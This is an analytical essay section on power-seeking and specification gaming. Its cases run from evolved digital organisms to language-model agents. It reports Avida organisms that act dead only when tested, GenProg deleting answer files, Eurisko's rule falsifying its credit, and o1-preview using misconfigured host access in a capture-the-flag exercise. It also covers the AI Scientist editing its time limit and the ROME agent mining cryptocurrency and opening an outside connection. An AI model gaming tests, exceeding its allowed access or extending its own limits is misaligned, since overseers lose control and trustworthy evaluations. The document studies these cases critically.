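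Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue those things. The third, which the argument for catastrophe depends on, is that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

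Hide-and-seek provides evidence for the first two claims in one small simulated environment. It provides little evidence about the gap that concerns Thorstad, because the agents had almost nothing to weigh against control. Locking a box took a hider a little time, and trapping a seeker harmed nothing the hider was rewarded for protecting. An agent with other values, or with a penalty for restricting its opponents, might have behaved quite differently.

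### The exploits that reached the list

Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, doesn't include locking boxes away. Its hide-and-seek entry has surfing and three other exploits. OpenAI described all four in captions to its blog post, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced them at the time.

In one case, before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run with it forever. This is ordinary specification gaming, because the hiders met the objective by staying out of sight but didn't really play the game. They gained a shield and much more space. The space might help with other goals, but a hider that can only stay hidden by running has little freedom to use it for anything else. The designers' remedy was a 10-point penalty, equal to the reward for ten steps of staying hidden.

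Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This exploits the simulated physics and, like surfing, lets a seeker get over obstacles. It adds fewer options than surfing does, because the seeker has to set up the ramp again for each launch and can't change direction by pushing a box around once it lands. The gain is closer to what Sims's jumping creatures got from colliding body parts, except that a seeker can use the jump to reach a place to search.

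The remaining exploit has had much less attention than surfing, but it is better evidence of power-seeking through specification gaming. Hiders used a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. According to Benson, they pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. The walls were supposed to be solid, so unlike locking, this wasn't part of the game. Removing the ramps gave the hiders control over what the seekers could do, and was useful only because it helped the hiders stay hidden.

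Removing a ramp is also more effective than locking it. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which is what made surfing possible, but without a ramp they can't get onto a box. The bug gave the hiders a more convenient way to keep ramps from the seekers. They could largely do this already within the rules, as in the arena where they pulled the ramp into their room.

The published descriptions of this exploit, about a sentence each, are too short to show how often it happened, at what stage of training, or whether the hiders searched for a weak spot in the wall or accidentally pushed a ramp through it while moving the ramp to the edge. In either case, training would have reinforced the behaviour if the hiders then stayed out of sight. The hiders gained control over their opponents by destroying a resource that they could no longer use either, which would have left them worse off if their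 next task had required a ramp.

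## Digital organisms that took processor time, food and a way past culling

Each game of hide-and-seek ended after 240 steps, and the agents then lost any control they had over boxes, ramps and opponents. Open-ended digital evolution has no such resets. Programs compete for the resources to copy themselves, with no fitness function, and a program can pass on a way of getting resources to its descendants for as long as their simulated world runs.

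Some digital organisms took resources more clearly than any agent in a video game or physics simulator did, but it is harder to describe those resources as a means to something else.

### How parasites evolved in Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray created a world called Tierra in 1990. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray counts a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He wanted to see structures that nobody had designed, and thought a fitness function chosen in advance would hinder this. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to tinker for years, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

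In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each creature in it is a short program with its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns to run. Only the creature that holds a piece of memory can write to it, but any creature can read or run another's code. The code mutates at random. When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing creatures, roughly oldest first, although those that make errors move up the queue. Ray used a simulated computer partly to keep the evolving programs from spreading like viruses. A creature can therefore gain a larger share of the simulation's processor time, but nothing outside the simulation.

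Ray wrote only the first creature, which has 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, reserves memory for a daughter of the same length, and calls a copying routine. This routine takes ten steps to copy each instruction, so copying accounts for most of the 839 steps in the first replication.

A single mutation can turn this creature's descendants into parasites:

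1. The mutation changes the marker at the start of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, the pattern that marks a creature's end.
2. The creature then measures its length as 45 instead of 80, and copies only its first 45 instructions into its daughter.
3. The daughter has no copying routine. When it calls for one, the system searches the surrounding memory for the right marker.
4. If an intact creature lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the daughter's processor runs that creature's routine and copies the daughter's own 45 instructions.

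The parasite runs its neighbour's code on its own processor, so it can use that code without carrying it, and it takes no time or memory directly from the host. Copying the parasite's 45 instructions takes about 450 steps, compared with 800 for the host's 80, which makes the parasite a strong competitor. But it needs hosts nearby. When they become scarce, its calls to their code fail, the errors move it closer to being culled, and the hosts recover.

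Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites. According to an explanation published by Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology, immune hosts' code doesn't retain a creature's location and size, so a parasite that runs it loses this information about itself. The hosts measure themselves again before each replication, which takes extra processor time. Some parasites overcame the defence by also remeasuring themselves.

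### Creatures that captured processors

A further type, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, did take its rivals' processor time. It also has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the first creature's. Its copying routine jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the program that called it. After each replication, the hyper-parasite also measures itself again and stores its location and length in the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers a processor is working with. Once a parasite's processor has run this code, it makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

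This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Creatures of 61 instructions then evolved that could replicate only next to others like them. To return to its own beginning, each of these creatures jumps to a marker at the end of the neighbour just before it in memory, and its processor continues from there into its own code. Sharing markers helped them become 24 percent smaller than the first creature. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between these neighbours, took control of processors passing from one to the next, and set the processors' registers to the cheaters' own location and length.

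| Creature | Instructions | What it uses or takes |
|---|---|---|
| First creature | 80 | Its own code and processor |
| Parasite | 45 | A neighbour's copying code |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | The processors of parasites |
| Social creature | 61 | Markers shared with its neighbours |
| Cheater | 27 | The processors of social creatures |

The hyper-parasite gains a resource and control, because it gets a second processor and determines what that processor does. The gain lasts beyond a single copy, and an extra processor would help with almost any task a program might have.

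Another creature got more processor time from the system itself. Ray found it at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. It was 36 instructions long but reserved 72 places in memory for each daughter. In that run, the length of a creature's turn depended on how much memory it held, so the unused half doubled its processor time. It had to adjust its copying loop to allow for the false length, which meant copying each instruction took six steps instead of five. With twice the time, this was equivalent to three steps, compared with ten for the first creature. Other creatures also couldn't write in the extra 36 places.

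Ray could make a creature's processor time proportional to its size so that selection wouldn't favour large or small creatures. A creature that gets processor time for empty space undermines that rule, and this is the closest Tierra comes to specification gaming. But Ray describes the doubling as another of the creature's adaptations, not as a failure. He hadn't specified what the creatures should achieve, so there was no objective to satisfy in the wrong way. Tierra therefore doesn't belong on a list of specification gaming, and *Specification Gaming Examples* doesn't include it.

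### The free births in PolyWorld

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world whose inhabitants have simple bodies, colour vision and small neural networks. They can move, eat, mate and fight. Everything they do uses energy, including running their neural networks, and they replace it by eating food that grows there or the carcasses of other organisms. An organism can store energy and use it for any action, so energy is a resource here in a way that it wasn't for Sims's twitching swimmers.

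PolyWorld has a fitness function at first. If too few organisms are alive, the program can breed new ones from those that score best for eating, mating, moving, living out their full lifespan and dying with energy left. Once a population sustains itself through its own births, this breeding stops and, as Yaeger puts it, "there is no fitness function except survival".

Yaeger's world was supposed to conserve energy, but in early versions each newborn started life with energy that its parents hadn't given up. Suppose a newborn has 50 units of energy, mating uses 4 units of its parents' combined energy, and killing and eating the newborn uses another 6. If the parents eat it immediately, they gain 40 units and can start again. If they had to provide the newborn's 50 units themselves, they would lose 10 units each time.

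Some organisms that flourished under the old rule hardly moved. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated and fought with each other, and ate the dead. After he changed the rule so that offspring got their energy from their parents, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, mostly near the corners of the world, where organisms that moved badly tended to collect.

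In the version on Krakovna's list, the species mated mainly to produce children that it could eat. But Yaeger tested this by removing the food that a dead organism normally leaves behind, and colonies of the same kind still emerged. He concluded that the main benefit of staying together was easy access to mates rather than food.

Giving newborns energy without taking it from their parents may have helped even without cannibalism. A newborn with a full store can mate before it needs to eat, and its offspring get the same free energy, so a crowded colony could survive on very little food. Yaeger doesn't say whether births already took energy from the parents when he removed the carcasses, so it's hard to tell how much each advantage contributed.

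There is also little reason to think that the organisms bred children intending to eat them later. Yaeger remarks that this behaviour would have been appropriate even if they had no vision. A colony of organisms that mate, fight and eat whatever they touch would produce the same result. The newborns that were eaten gained nothing, so the behaviour benefited the lineage but not every member of it.

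The cannibals did defeat Yaeger's intention. He wanted energy to balance, and PolyWorld plots the energy entering and leaving the food supply so that he could check. If the environment is part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues hold, the births that required no energy were a fault in the specification. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a similar fault in a 2018 game that simulates evolution. Creatures in the game could gain energy by suffocating themselves, until the programmer removed the trick.

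### How Avida's organisms got past a test

Avida is another world of self-copying programs, but its designers also reward useful calculations. According to the science magazine Discover (2005), the physicist Chris Adami fed the organisms numbers and let them reproduce faster if they could read the numbers, and faster still if they could add them. An organism that performs such a task runs its code faster.

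Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Gains in replication speed would have confused the results, so he tried to block them. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused after every mutation and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

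Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating when they received them. They looked dead in the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

To recognise a test, a program only needs to behave differently for different inputs. The system deleted every faster mutant whose speed showed up in the test, so it selected for faster mutants whose speed didn't show there, and these survived and multiplied.

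Lehman and colleagues describe a related effect in Aevol, another evolution simulator, as genes "hiding" from natural selection. Researchers increased the penalty for releasing a substance that helped neighbouring organisms, and most populations soon lost the genes for it. Some kept them because those genes shared a stretch of code with genes that the organisms needed to live, so mutations could rarely remove one without damaging the other. Neither this effect nor "playing dead" in Avida requires any planning.

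### Passing the test half of the time

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal one, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used randomness to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task half of the time has a 50 percent chance of skipping it during the test and surviving.

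Some made-up figures show why this helps mutants spread. Suppose that in each round an ordinary organism leaves two copies and then dies, while one that performs the task leaves four. A mutant that always performs the task fails the test. Out of 100 mutants that perform it half of the time, about 50 pass, and these leave three copies each on average. They number 150 after one round and 450 after two, while 100 ordinary organisms would have grown to 200 and then 400.

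The mutants are therefore ahead after two rounds. They lose half their number once, at the test, but benefit from their extra speed in every later round. Ofria's system didn't retest exact copies, because it tested an organism only when a mutation occurred.

His final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and, during the experiment, delete any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors, so that a lucky result in a single test no longer protected a lineage.

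Avida is a clear case of specification gaming. In the test, the organisms obeyed the rule against replicating faster than their parents, but they defeated Ofria's purpose of keeping replication rates from rising. They gained processor time and escaped deletion, both of which would help with many other goals. They only responded to the test and had no control over it, unlike the repair programs that deleted the files a test relied on.

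Halting in the test also looks more like a means to an end than taking resources in Tierra does. Halting had no benefit in itself, and an organism that stops replicating normally disappears. It spread only because it let a faster organism survive to replicate elsewhere.

### Selected for taking resources, or taking them as a means

An agent takes a resource as a means if its reason is that it expects the resource to help it reach some other goal. Selection can favour taking resources without any such expectation. Creatures that happen to capture processors leave more copies, so later creatures capture processors too. In Tierra, processor time does lead to more copies, but so directly that being good at getting processor time is almost the same as being good at replicating.

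The difference shows in what the taker could do with its gain if its goal changed. The version of Carlsmith's grid system that breaks into other computers could use them for a new task. A hyper-parasite's captured processor would be just as useful for a new task, but the hyper-parasite only has code for copying itself.

Tierra also can't show that agents with different goals will seek the same resources, which is the central claim of instrumental convergence. Its creatures have many different ways of life, but selection favours all of them for the same result, replication. Parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters all found ways to replicate with less computation or get more processor time. We can learn a lot from this about which strategies succeed in Tierra, but very little about agents that want something other than replication.

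Selection also has trouble reaching a gain if the steps towards it bring no benefit themselves. In an Avida experiment reported by Discover, organisms evolved a complex operation for comparing binary numbers in 23 of 50 trials. When the researchers removed the rewards for simpler operations, it never evolved. An agent that plans could work out several steps with no immediate benefit because it can predict where they lead, so it could pursue a resource that neither it nor any ancestor had ever benefited from.

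Evolved lineages sometimes appear to make that kind of investment. In the same line of work, Lehman and colleagues report two cases in which a mutation halved an organism's fitness and later helped its descendants perform the complex operation. But the later benefit can't explain why the mutation happened or why its carriers survived long enough for it to help. The carriers were lucky, and researchers trace back the lineages that succeeded.

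The lesson about Ofria's test does carry over to agents that plan. Removing agents that fail a test also favours any that behave well only in the test, whether or not they understand what is going on. An agent that plans might get to the same behaviour sooner by working out what the test is for. Avida shows that the behaviour can arise without that understanding, but not how likely a planner would be to try to game the test.

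Selection also doesn't reliably keep options open the way an agent that valued them would. Lehman and colleagues write that when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short run, but it also ended the organisms' ability to adapt. An evolved population's failure to take a resource or keep an option is therefore no evidence that an agent able to see its value would do the same.

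## Programs that deleted the answers, crashed opponents or misled the judge

The organisms that played dead in Avida could respond to Ofria's test but couldn't change it. Other programs could reach the files, opponents or records that decided their scores, and some raised their scores by interfering with those instead of doing the task.

### How GenProg passed tests without repairing anything

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty programs. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. As Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, some tests trigger the bug and others check that the program still does what it must. GenProg makes randomly altered copies of the program, and copies that pass more tests leave more offspring. The search ends when a copy passes every test.

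In his keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) described what went wrong in his own work on GenProg. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

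The "repaired" program was worse than the original, which sorted correctly some of the time. GenProg also worked on a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which send data to a server. It removed the server's ability to handle POST requests, because none of the five tests of normal behaviour used them. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair. Both programs passed the tests by losing an ability the tests didn't properly check, so these are score-only exploits.

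In the second well-known exploit, a program tampered with its test. GenProg compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. According to Lehman and colleagues, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores after several generations, though they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks when they were missing.

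Selection can hardly have taught GenProg to delete the files, though *Specification Gaming Examples* says that it "learns" to do so. Once the files were gone, every candidate tested afterwards got a perfect score, so the one that had deleted them had no advantage over those candidates. Suppose GenProg tests 40 candidates in order and the 17th deletes the files. The first 16 keep their real scores, while the 17th and the 23 after it all score perfectly, even though those 23 deleted nothing.

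The deletion was therefore almost certainly a chance mutation. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the story. That paper doesn't mention the deletion, but it explains how such accidents can happen. The method copied, deleted, swapped and recombined a program's low-level instructions with no safety checks, so a mutant could do almost anything. The researchers ran the mutants in a virtual machine to protect their computers, and some mutants didn't stop when sent the usual signals.

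The third exploit got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers had set to catch programs stuck in infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no computation, they never reached the limit. Sleeping kept the programs from being stopped, but it gained them no computing power, since they used less processor time than a working program and couldn't do anything while they slept.

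Some of GenProg's other mutants did use up resources or interfere with the machine. Weimer lists some that shut down the command shell that had started them, and others that kept reserving memory until Linux began killing processes, sometimes including GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers were running the programs, warned the developers that they looked like spammers.

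These incidents sound more like power-seeking than returning an empty list does, but there is no sign that they raised any program's score. A mutant that kills GenProg also ends the search, so it can't have offspring. The incidents were probably side effects of running random code with too much access.

### Changing a test once or keeping control over it

A program can influence its evaluation by making a single change that fixes its score, or by gaining a lasting ability to affect the test, its opponents or the judge. The lasting ability is much closer to power, because the program could use it again, perhaps for a different purpose.

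The program made a single change when it deleted the answer files, which stayed missing until somebody restored them. It gained no new access, because the researchers had already let candidates write to the place where they kept the answers. If they had put the files back and run the same program again, it might have deleted them again, but it couldn't have written new answers or chosen which candidates passed. Making the files read-only would have ended its influence.

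GenProg's candidates also had no information about what the files were for, unlike the language models that have since altered tests. The deletion shows that a program with access to its own test can damage it by accident. But the deletion gave the program no advantage over other candidates, so it doesn't show that optimisation favours control over tests.

### The move that used up opponents' memory

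Crashing an opponent is different because one program wins and its rival loses. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most used standard search methods, but one entry was a neural network evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen had used the same method in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go* to evolve players that could beat a simple Go program without being given any knowledge of the game.

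The network had to be able to choose any square on an endless board, so its designers gave its output units an exponential activation function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the unit's total input. An input of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and an input of 9 gives about 8,100. A small change in the network can therefore move its choice thousands of squares away.

The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include every new move. For example, a program that used one byte per square would need about 66 million bytes to store a board with 8,100 squares on each side, nearly all the memory of a computer with 64 megabytes. An input of 10 instead of 9 would require more than seven times as much. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

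The outputs were so sensitive that chance variation could easily have produced the first distant move. Selection then favoured it because networks that opened with such a move won a lot of games. This case is therefore better evidence than the deleted-files case that optimisation can favour control over others.

The network's control was limited to making certain opponents crash. It could do this again in later matches, but it couldn't choose an opponent's moves or use the opponent's memory for anything. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed.

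The network also may not have broken any rules. Lehman and colleagues call the moves "non-existent", and Krakovna's list calls them invalid, but it is hard to see why a distant square would be illegal on an infinite board. If the moves were legal, the fault lay in the opponents' programs. The trick still defeated the purpose of the contest, which was presumably to find out who could write the best five-in-a-row player.

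### Undying troops that crashed the game

*Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (2008) describes how Salge, Lipski and colleagues evolved AI players for Rise of Atlantis, a turn-based strategy game still in development. Players hire troops, gather resources and fight. The researchers wanted to find flaws in the rules before human players did.

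The researchers started with 128 randomly generated players, matched them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left to produce the next generation. They don't explain how they scored a crashed match, but they report that crashing the game was an advantage because losers were more likely to be deleted. Several players evolved ways to crash it. Nothing in the original account shows that they waited until they were about to lose, though retellings can give that impression.

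The most elaborate crash worked like this:

1. The AI stopped feeding one of its heroes, who came close to death and became very inefficient.
2. The hero hired troops in a village. The number hired depended on the hero's efficiency, and the calculation could give a unit of zero people.
3. When the unit lost a person, its headcount fell to −1. The game erased a unit only when losses brought the count to exactly zero, so this one could never die.
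4. The undying unit produced food and gold every turn, and it crashed the game when a battle simulation involved it.

*Specification Gaming Examples* mentions the crashes but not the food and gold, which are better evidence of a gain in resources. A player can store both and use them for almost any plan in the game. The selection process rewarded survival rather than wealth, so food and gold could help only as a means to survival, and the designers had certainly not meant a unit of −1 people to supply them. Both are useless after a crash, so a player could use them only while it kept the unit out of battle. Salge and colleagues attribute the strategy to the advantage of crashing and don't show whether the food and gold helped it spread.

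The same experiment produced a clearer example of gathering resources. One AI hired as many troops as it could and had them all harvest grain. They ate some of it, and the AI sold the rest to pay for more troops. The price was supposed to collapse when the villagers had too much grain, but grain normally sold for only two gold pieces, and no price could fall below one.

Every person in a troop needs one unit of food and one gold piece per turn. Suppose each person harvests five units of grain, eats one and sells four at the minimum price, making a profit of three gold pieces after wages. If hiring another person costs 30, ten workers can pay for an eleventh every turn, and the workforce doubles in about seven turns. The strategy disappeared when the designers changed the minimum price.

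The grain strategy gained resources as a means to winning, but players are supposed to gather resources in this game. The only flaw was the unlimited demand for grain. The researchers had set out to find such flaws, so the AI did what they wanted when it found this one.

The researchers tested three kinds of AI, and the simplest was the best at finding both strategies and bugs. Its units acted separately on drives such as hunger, fear and curiosity, with no overall plan, so planning doesn't seem to have been the key to finding the flaws. Salge and colleagues attribute its success to speed, which let it play more games in the same time. Playing more games made it more likely to try, by chance, something strange that human testers would instinctively avoid, such as starving a hero before sending him to recruit.

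### The hand between the camera and the object

When people judge an agent's behaviour, the agent can raise its score by affecting what they see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on human ratings instead of a reward function written in advance. A person watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned to give higher total rewards to the clips people preferred, and the agent trained on those predicted rewards.

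If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it estimates the chance that a person will prefer the first as

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal totals give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit people's choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the predictor had to score most of the agent's behaviour without their help.

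OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but only appeared to, because it put its hand between the camera and the object. A rater with a single view can't easily judge depth, since everything along one line of sight lands on the same point in the image. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

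The robot controlled part of what the rater could see, but only from one position and for one task. It gained no ability to move the object. If someone had changed the goal to lifting the object into a box, the hand would have had no advantage over one that had never tried to grasp it.

Each time a person preferred a clip of a false grasp, the predictor learned to score that position higher, and it then rewarded the agent for similar behaviour that nobody had watched. The mistake could therefore affect the judging for longer than a single misleading clip would, but the agent couldn't direct this effect, and new ratings could correct it.

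Krakovna's list describes the hand as pretending to grasp "to trick the human evaluator", which implies an intention that the evidence doesn't support. The agent only had to try different positions and get more reward when the hand happened to line up with the object. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent knew a person was watching.

### The Eurisko rule that gave itself credit

Eurisko is the oldest of these cases, and retellings have changed several details. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing the program at Stanford University in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from set theory to chip design. He published his own account, *EURISKO*, in 1983.

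Eurisko stored every concept as a record with named slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000 rating how valuable the concept had proved. Another named the concept's creator, either a person or one of Eurisko's own rules. The rules had the same kind of record, so Eurisko could evaluate and change them too. George Johnson's 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, describes how, as Eurisko worked on a space-battle game, the creator slots held Lenat's name at first and then, increasingly, the names of rules.

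In that game, Traveller, each player designs a fleet of futuristic warships with a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning and losing designs, and drew general rules from the differences. Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours of running time and removed rules he thought were bad. The resulting fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982.

*Specification Gaming Examples* gives a fleet of "stationary and defenseless ships" as an example of how Eurisko won, but this doesn't match either fleet in Lenat's account. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. Eurisko did exploit odd rules, though. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which meant the first hit left 100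 people and the ship still had enough crew.

The 1981 fleet also included a tiny ship that normal enemies couldn't hit. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then effectively start again, which kept open the option to win. Eurisko found this design by chance, when an otherwise terrible fleet was reduced to a lifeboat that the enemy could never hit. The loopholes suited Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but not the organisers, who banned repairs the following year.

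The better-known incident happened when Eurisko was working on heuristics. One of the first rules it produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined the rule and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

H59 was one rule inside a larger program and wasn't playing a game, although Krakovna's list describes it as a "game-playing agent" that gains points by inserting its name as an author. Worth was also more useful than points because, when several rules applied to a task, Eurisko gave priority to those with higher Worth if other considerations were equal. A high Worth could therefore give H59 more chances to run, and so more chances to insert its name. Lenat doesn't report whether this happened.

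H59 comes closer to lasting influence than the deleted files, the crashes or the robot hand. It could keep its high Worth from one task to the next, and that Worth would have given it priority even in a completely different job. The rule got this advantage by falsifying the records that Eurisko used to evaluate it.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have reached any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. But Lenat had given the rules this access himself, and he doesn't report that H59 tried to change a safeguard. Eurisko could also rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat writes that this always resulted in bugs.

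In another experiment, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. This could have given one rule control over whether nearly all the other machine-made rules survived. But the rule was also machine-made, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

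## Language-model agents that gained time, access or computing power

Most of the earlier systems could use what they gained only inside a game, a simulator or a test. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model issues commands to a computer, reads the results and chooses the next command. It works with real files, processors and sometimes networks, so it can gain things that people also value. Many of these agents also write out their reasoning as they go, called a chain of thought. This provides evidence about purpose that a boat or an evolved circuit couldn't, although the reasoning doesn't always match what determines the model's behavior.

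An agent may gain access because its assigned task requires it, and have no use for that access once the task is done. An agent that gained more than its task required, in a form that would still be useful afterwards, would be much closer to what people fear when they talk about power-seeking AI.

### A security exercise that failed to start

The first well-known case comes from OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1-preview, a safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which it succeeds by retrieving a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.

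In one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's test setup kept the target machine from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it looked for the cause and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the controls of the computer hosting the exercise. It used them to find the broken machine and briefly tried to diagnose the fault. When that failed, it started a modified copy of the machine that revealed the flag.

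OpenAI called this benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. But it also wrote that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to achieve it.

This description is fair, because controlling the host computer would help with many other tasks on it, and the model used that control only to get the flag. The behaviour was also specification gaming, since the challenge was supposed to require finding a weakness in the target's software. OpenAI reports that most of the challenges its models solved involved shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen. Such shortcuts usually bring no extra access. In one challenge, for example, a simple programming technique worked in place of an advanced one.

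Still, the model used access that was already open, and OpenAI's security didn't depend on that access being closed. OpenAI describes no use of the controls beyond repairing the exercise and getting the flag. The case is also a single attempt by a version of the model without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the released one. OpenAI reported no such reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks in its later system card for the finished o1 model. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what the finished model would have done if the same exercise had broken in the same way.

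### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) presents Sakana AI's system for automating research. The system writes and runs its own experiments, then writes papers about them. The researchers limited how long the experiments could run. When some took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

More computing time would have helped the system, because it couldn't report results from an experiment that didn't finish. How far it went beyond the needs of the task depends on how much time it tried to get. If an experiment needs three hours and the limit is two, raising the limit to three gives the system exactly what it needs, but raising it to 300 leaves a large surplus it could use to run other things. The researchers write that the system tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily", but they give no figures and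 don't say whether the attempts worked.

Programmers commonly raise a time limit when a program times out, and this limit was in code that the system could edit. A person would probably know that the limit was there for a reason, but the system may have treated it as just another cause of errors.

The same researchers report two incidents that sound more alarming but look like programming mistakes with too few safeguards. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until somebody stopped it by hand. In another, it saved a copy of its progress after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither seems to have helped with anything. The relaunching resembles self-replication, but the researchers describe no purpose for the extra copies, and filling a disk leaves a program less room to work in. The researchers acknowledge that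 they had barely isolated the system from the computer it ran on.

### How Alibaba's firewall caught an agent mining cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a striking case of an agent taking resources. The paper mainly describes ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks, and the system the team built to train it. The agents practise in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep their actions from affecting anything else.

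The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs.

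The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone control the server remotely. It had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had provided for training.

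The team writes that no prompt asked for any of this and that the tasks didn't require it. They describe the behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while reinforcement learning optimises it. They responded by building training examples that contain security traps, with model solutions that avoid them. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

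This appears to be a better example of gaining resources than anything in the classic lists. Processing power and money are useful for many goals, the designers clearly didn't want the agent to take them, and an outside connection might have outlasted the episode. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the story to the old warning that powerful AI systems will have "convergent instrumental goals". However, it's much less clear why the agent did it.

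### Doubts about the ROME case

The phrase "instrumental side effects" is hard to interpret, because a side effect needn't help with anything. The team describes programming tasks with automatic tests of the agent's code, and it's difficult to see how cryptocurrency would help code pass a test. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a way to get a high score, but the researchers don't identify any score that it raised, and if it raised none, it wasn't specification gaming.

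The published evidence is also thin. The account of the incident is a few paragraphs long and includes no logs, no excerpts from the agent's reasoning, and no figures for how often the mining happened or how much processing power it used. It also omits where the coins would have gone, and the agent would have gained no money if they went to an account it couldn't use.

The logs matter because the matching times alone don't show that an agent triggered an alert. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so some agent is running code at almost any moment. To connect an alert to an agent, the researchers would need to trace it to a particular sandbox and find the commands there. They write that they found the agent's commands, which is much stronger evidence, but readers can't check this themselves.

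Even a complete log of commands might not show where the idea came from. Online commenters suggested that an employee or an intruder could have been responsible, or that someone had hidden instructions in material the agent read. Live Science raises the possibility that the model had learned about mining from its training data, which could explain how it knew what to do but not why it did it.

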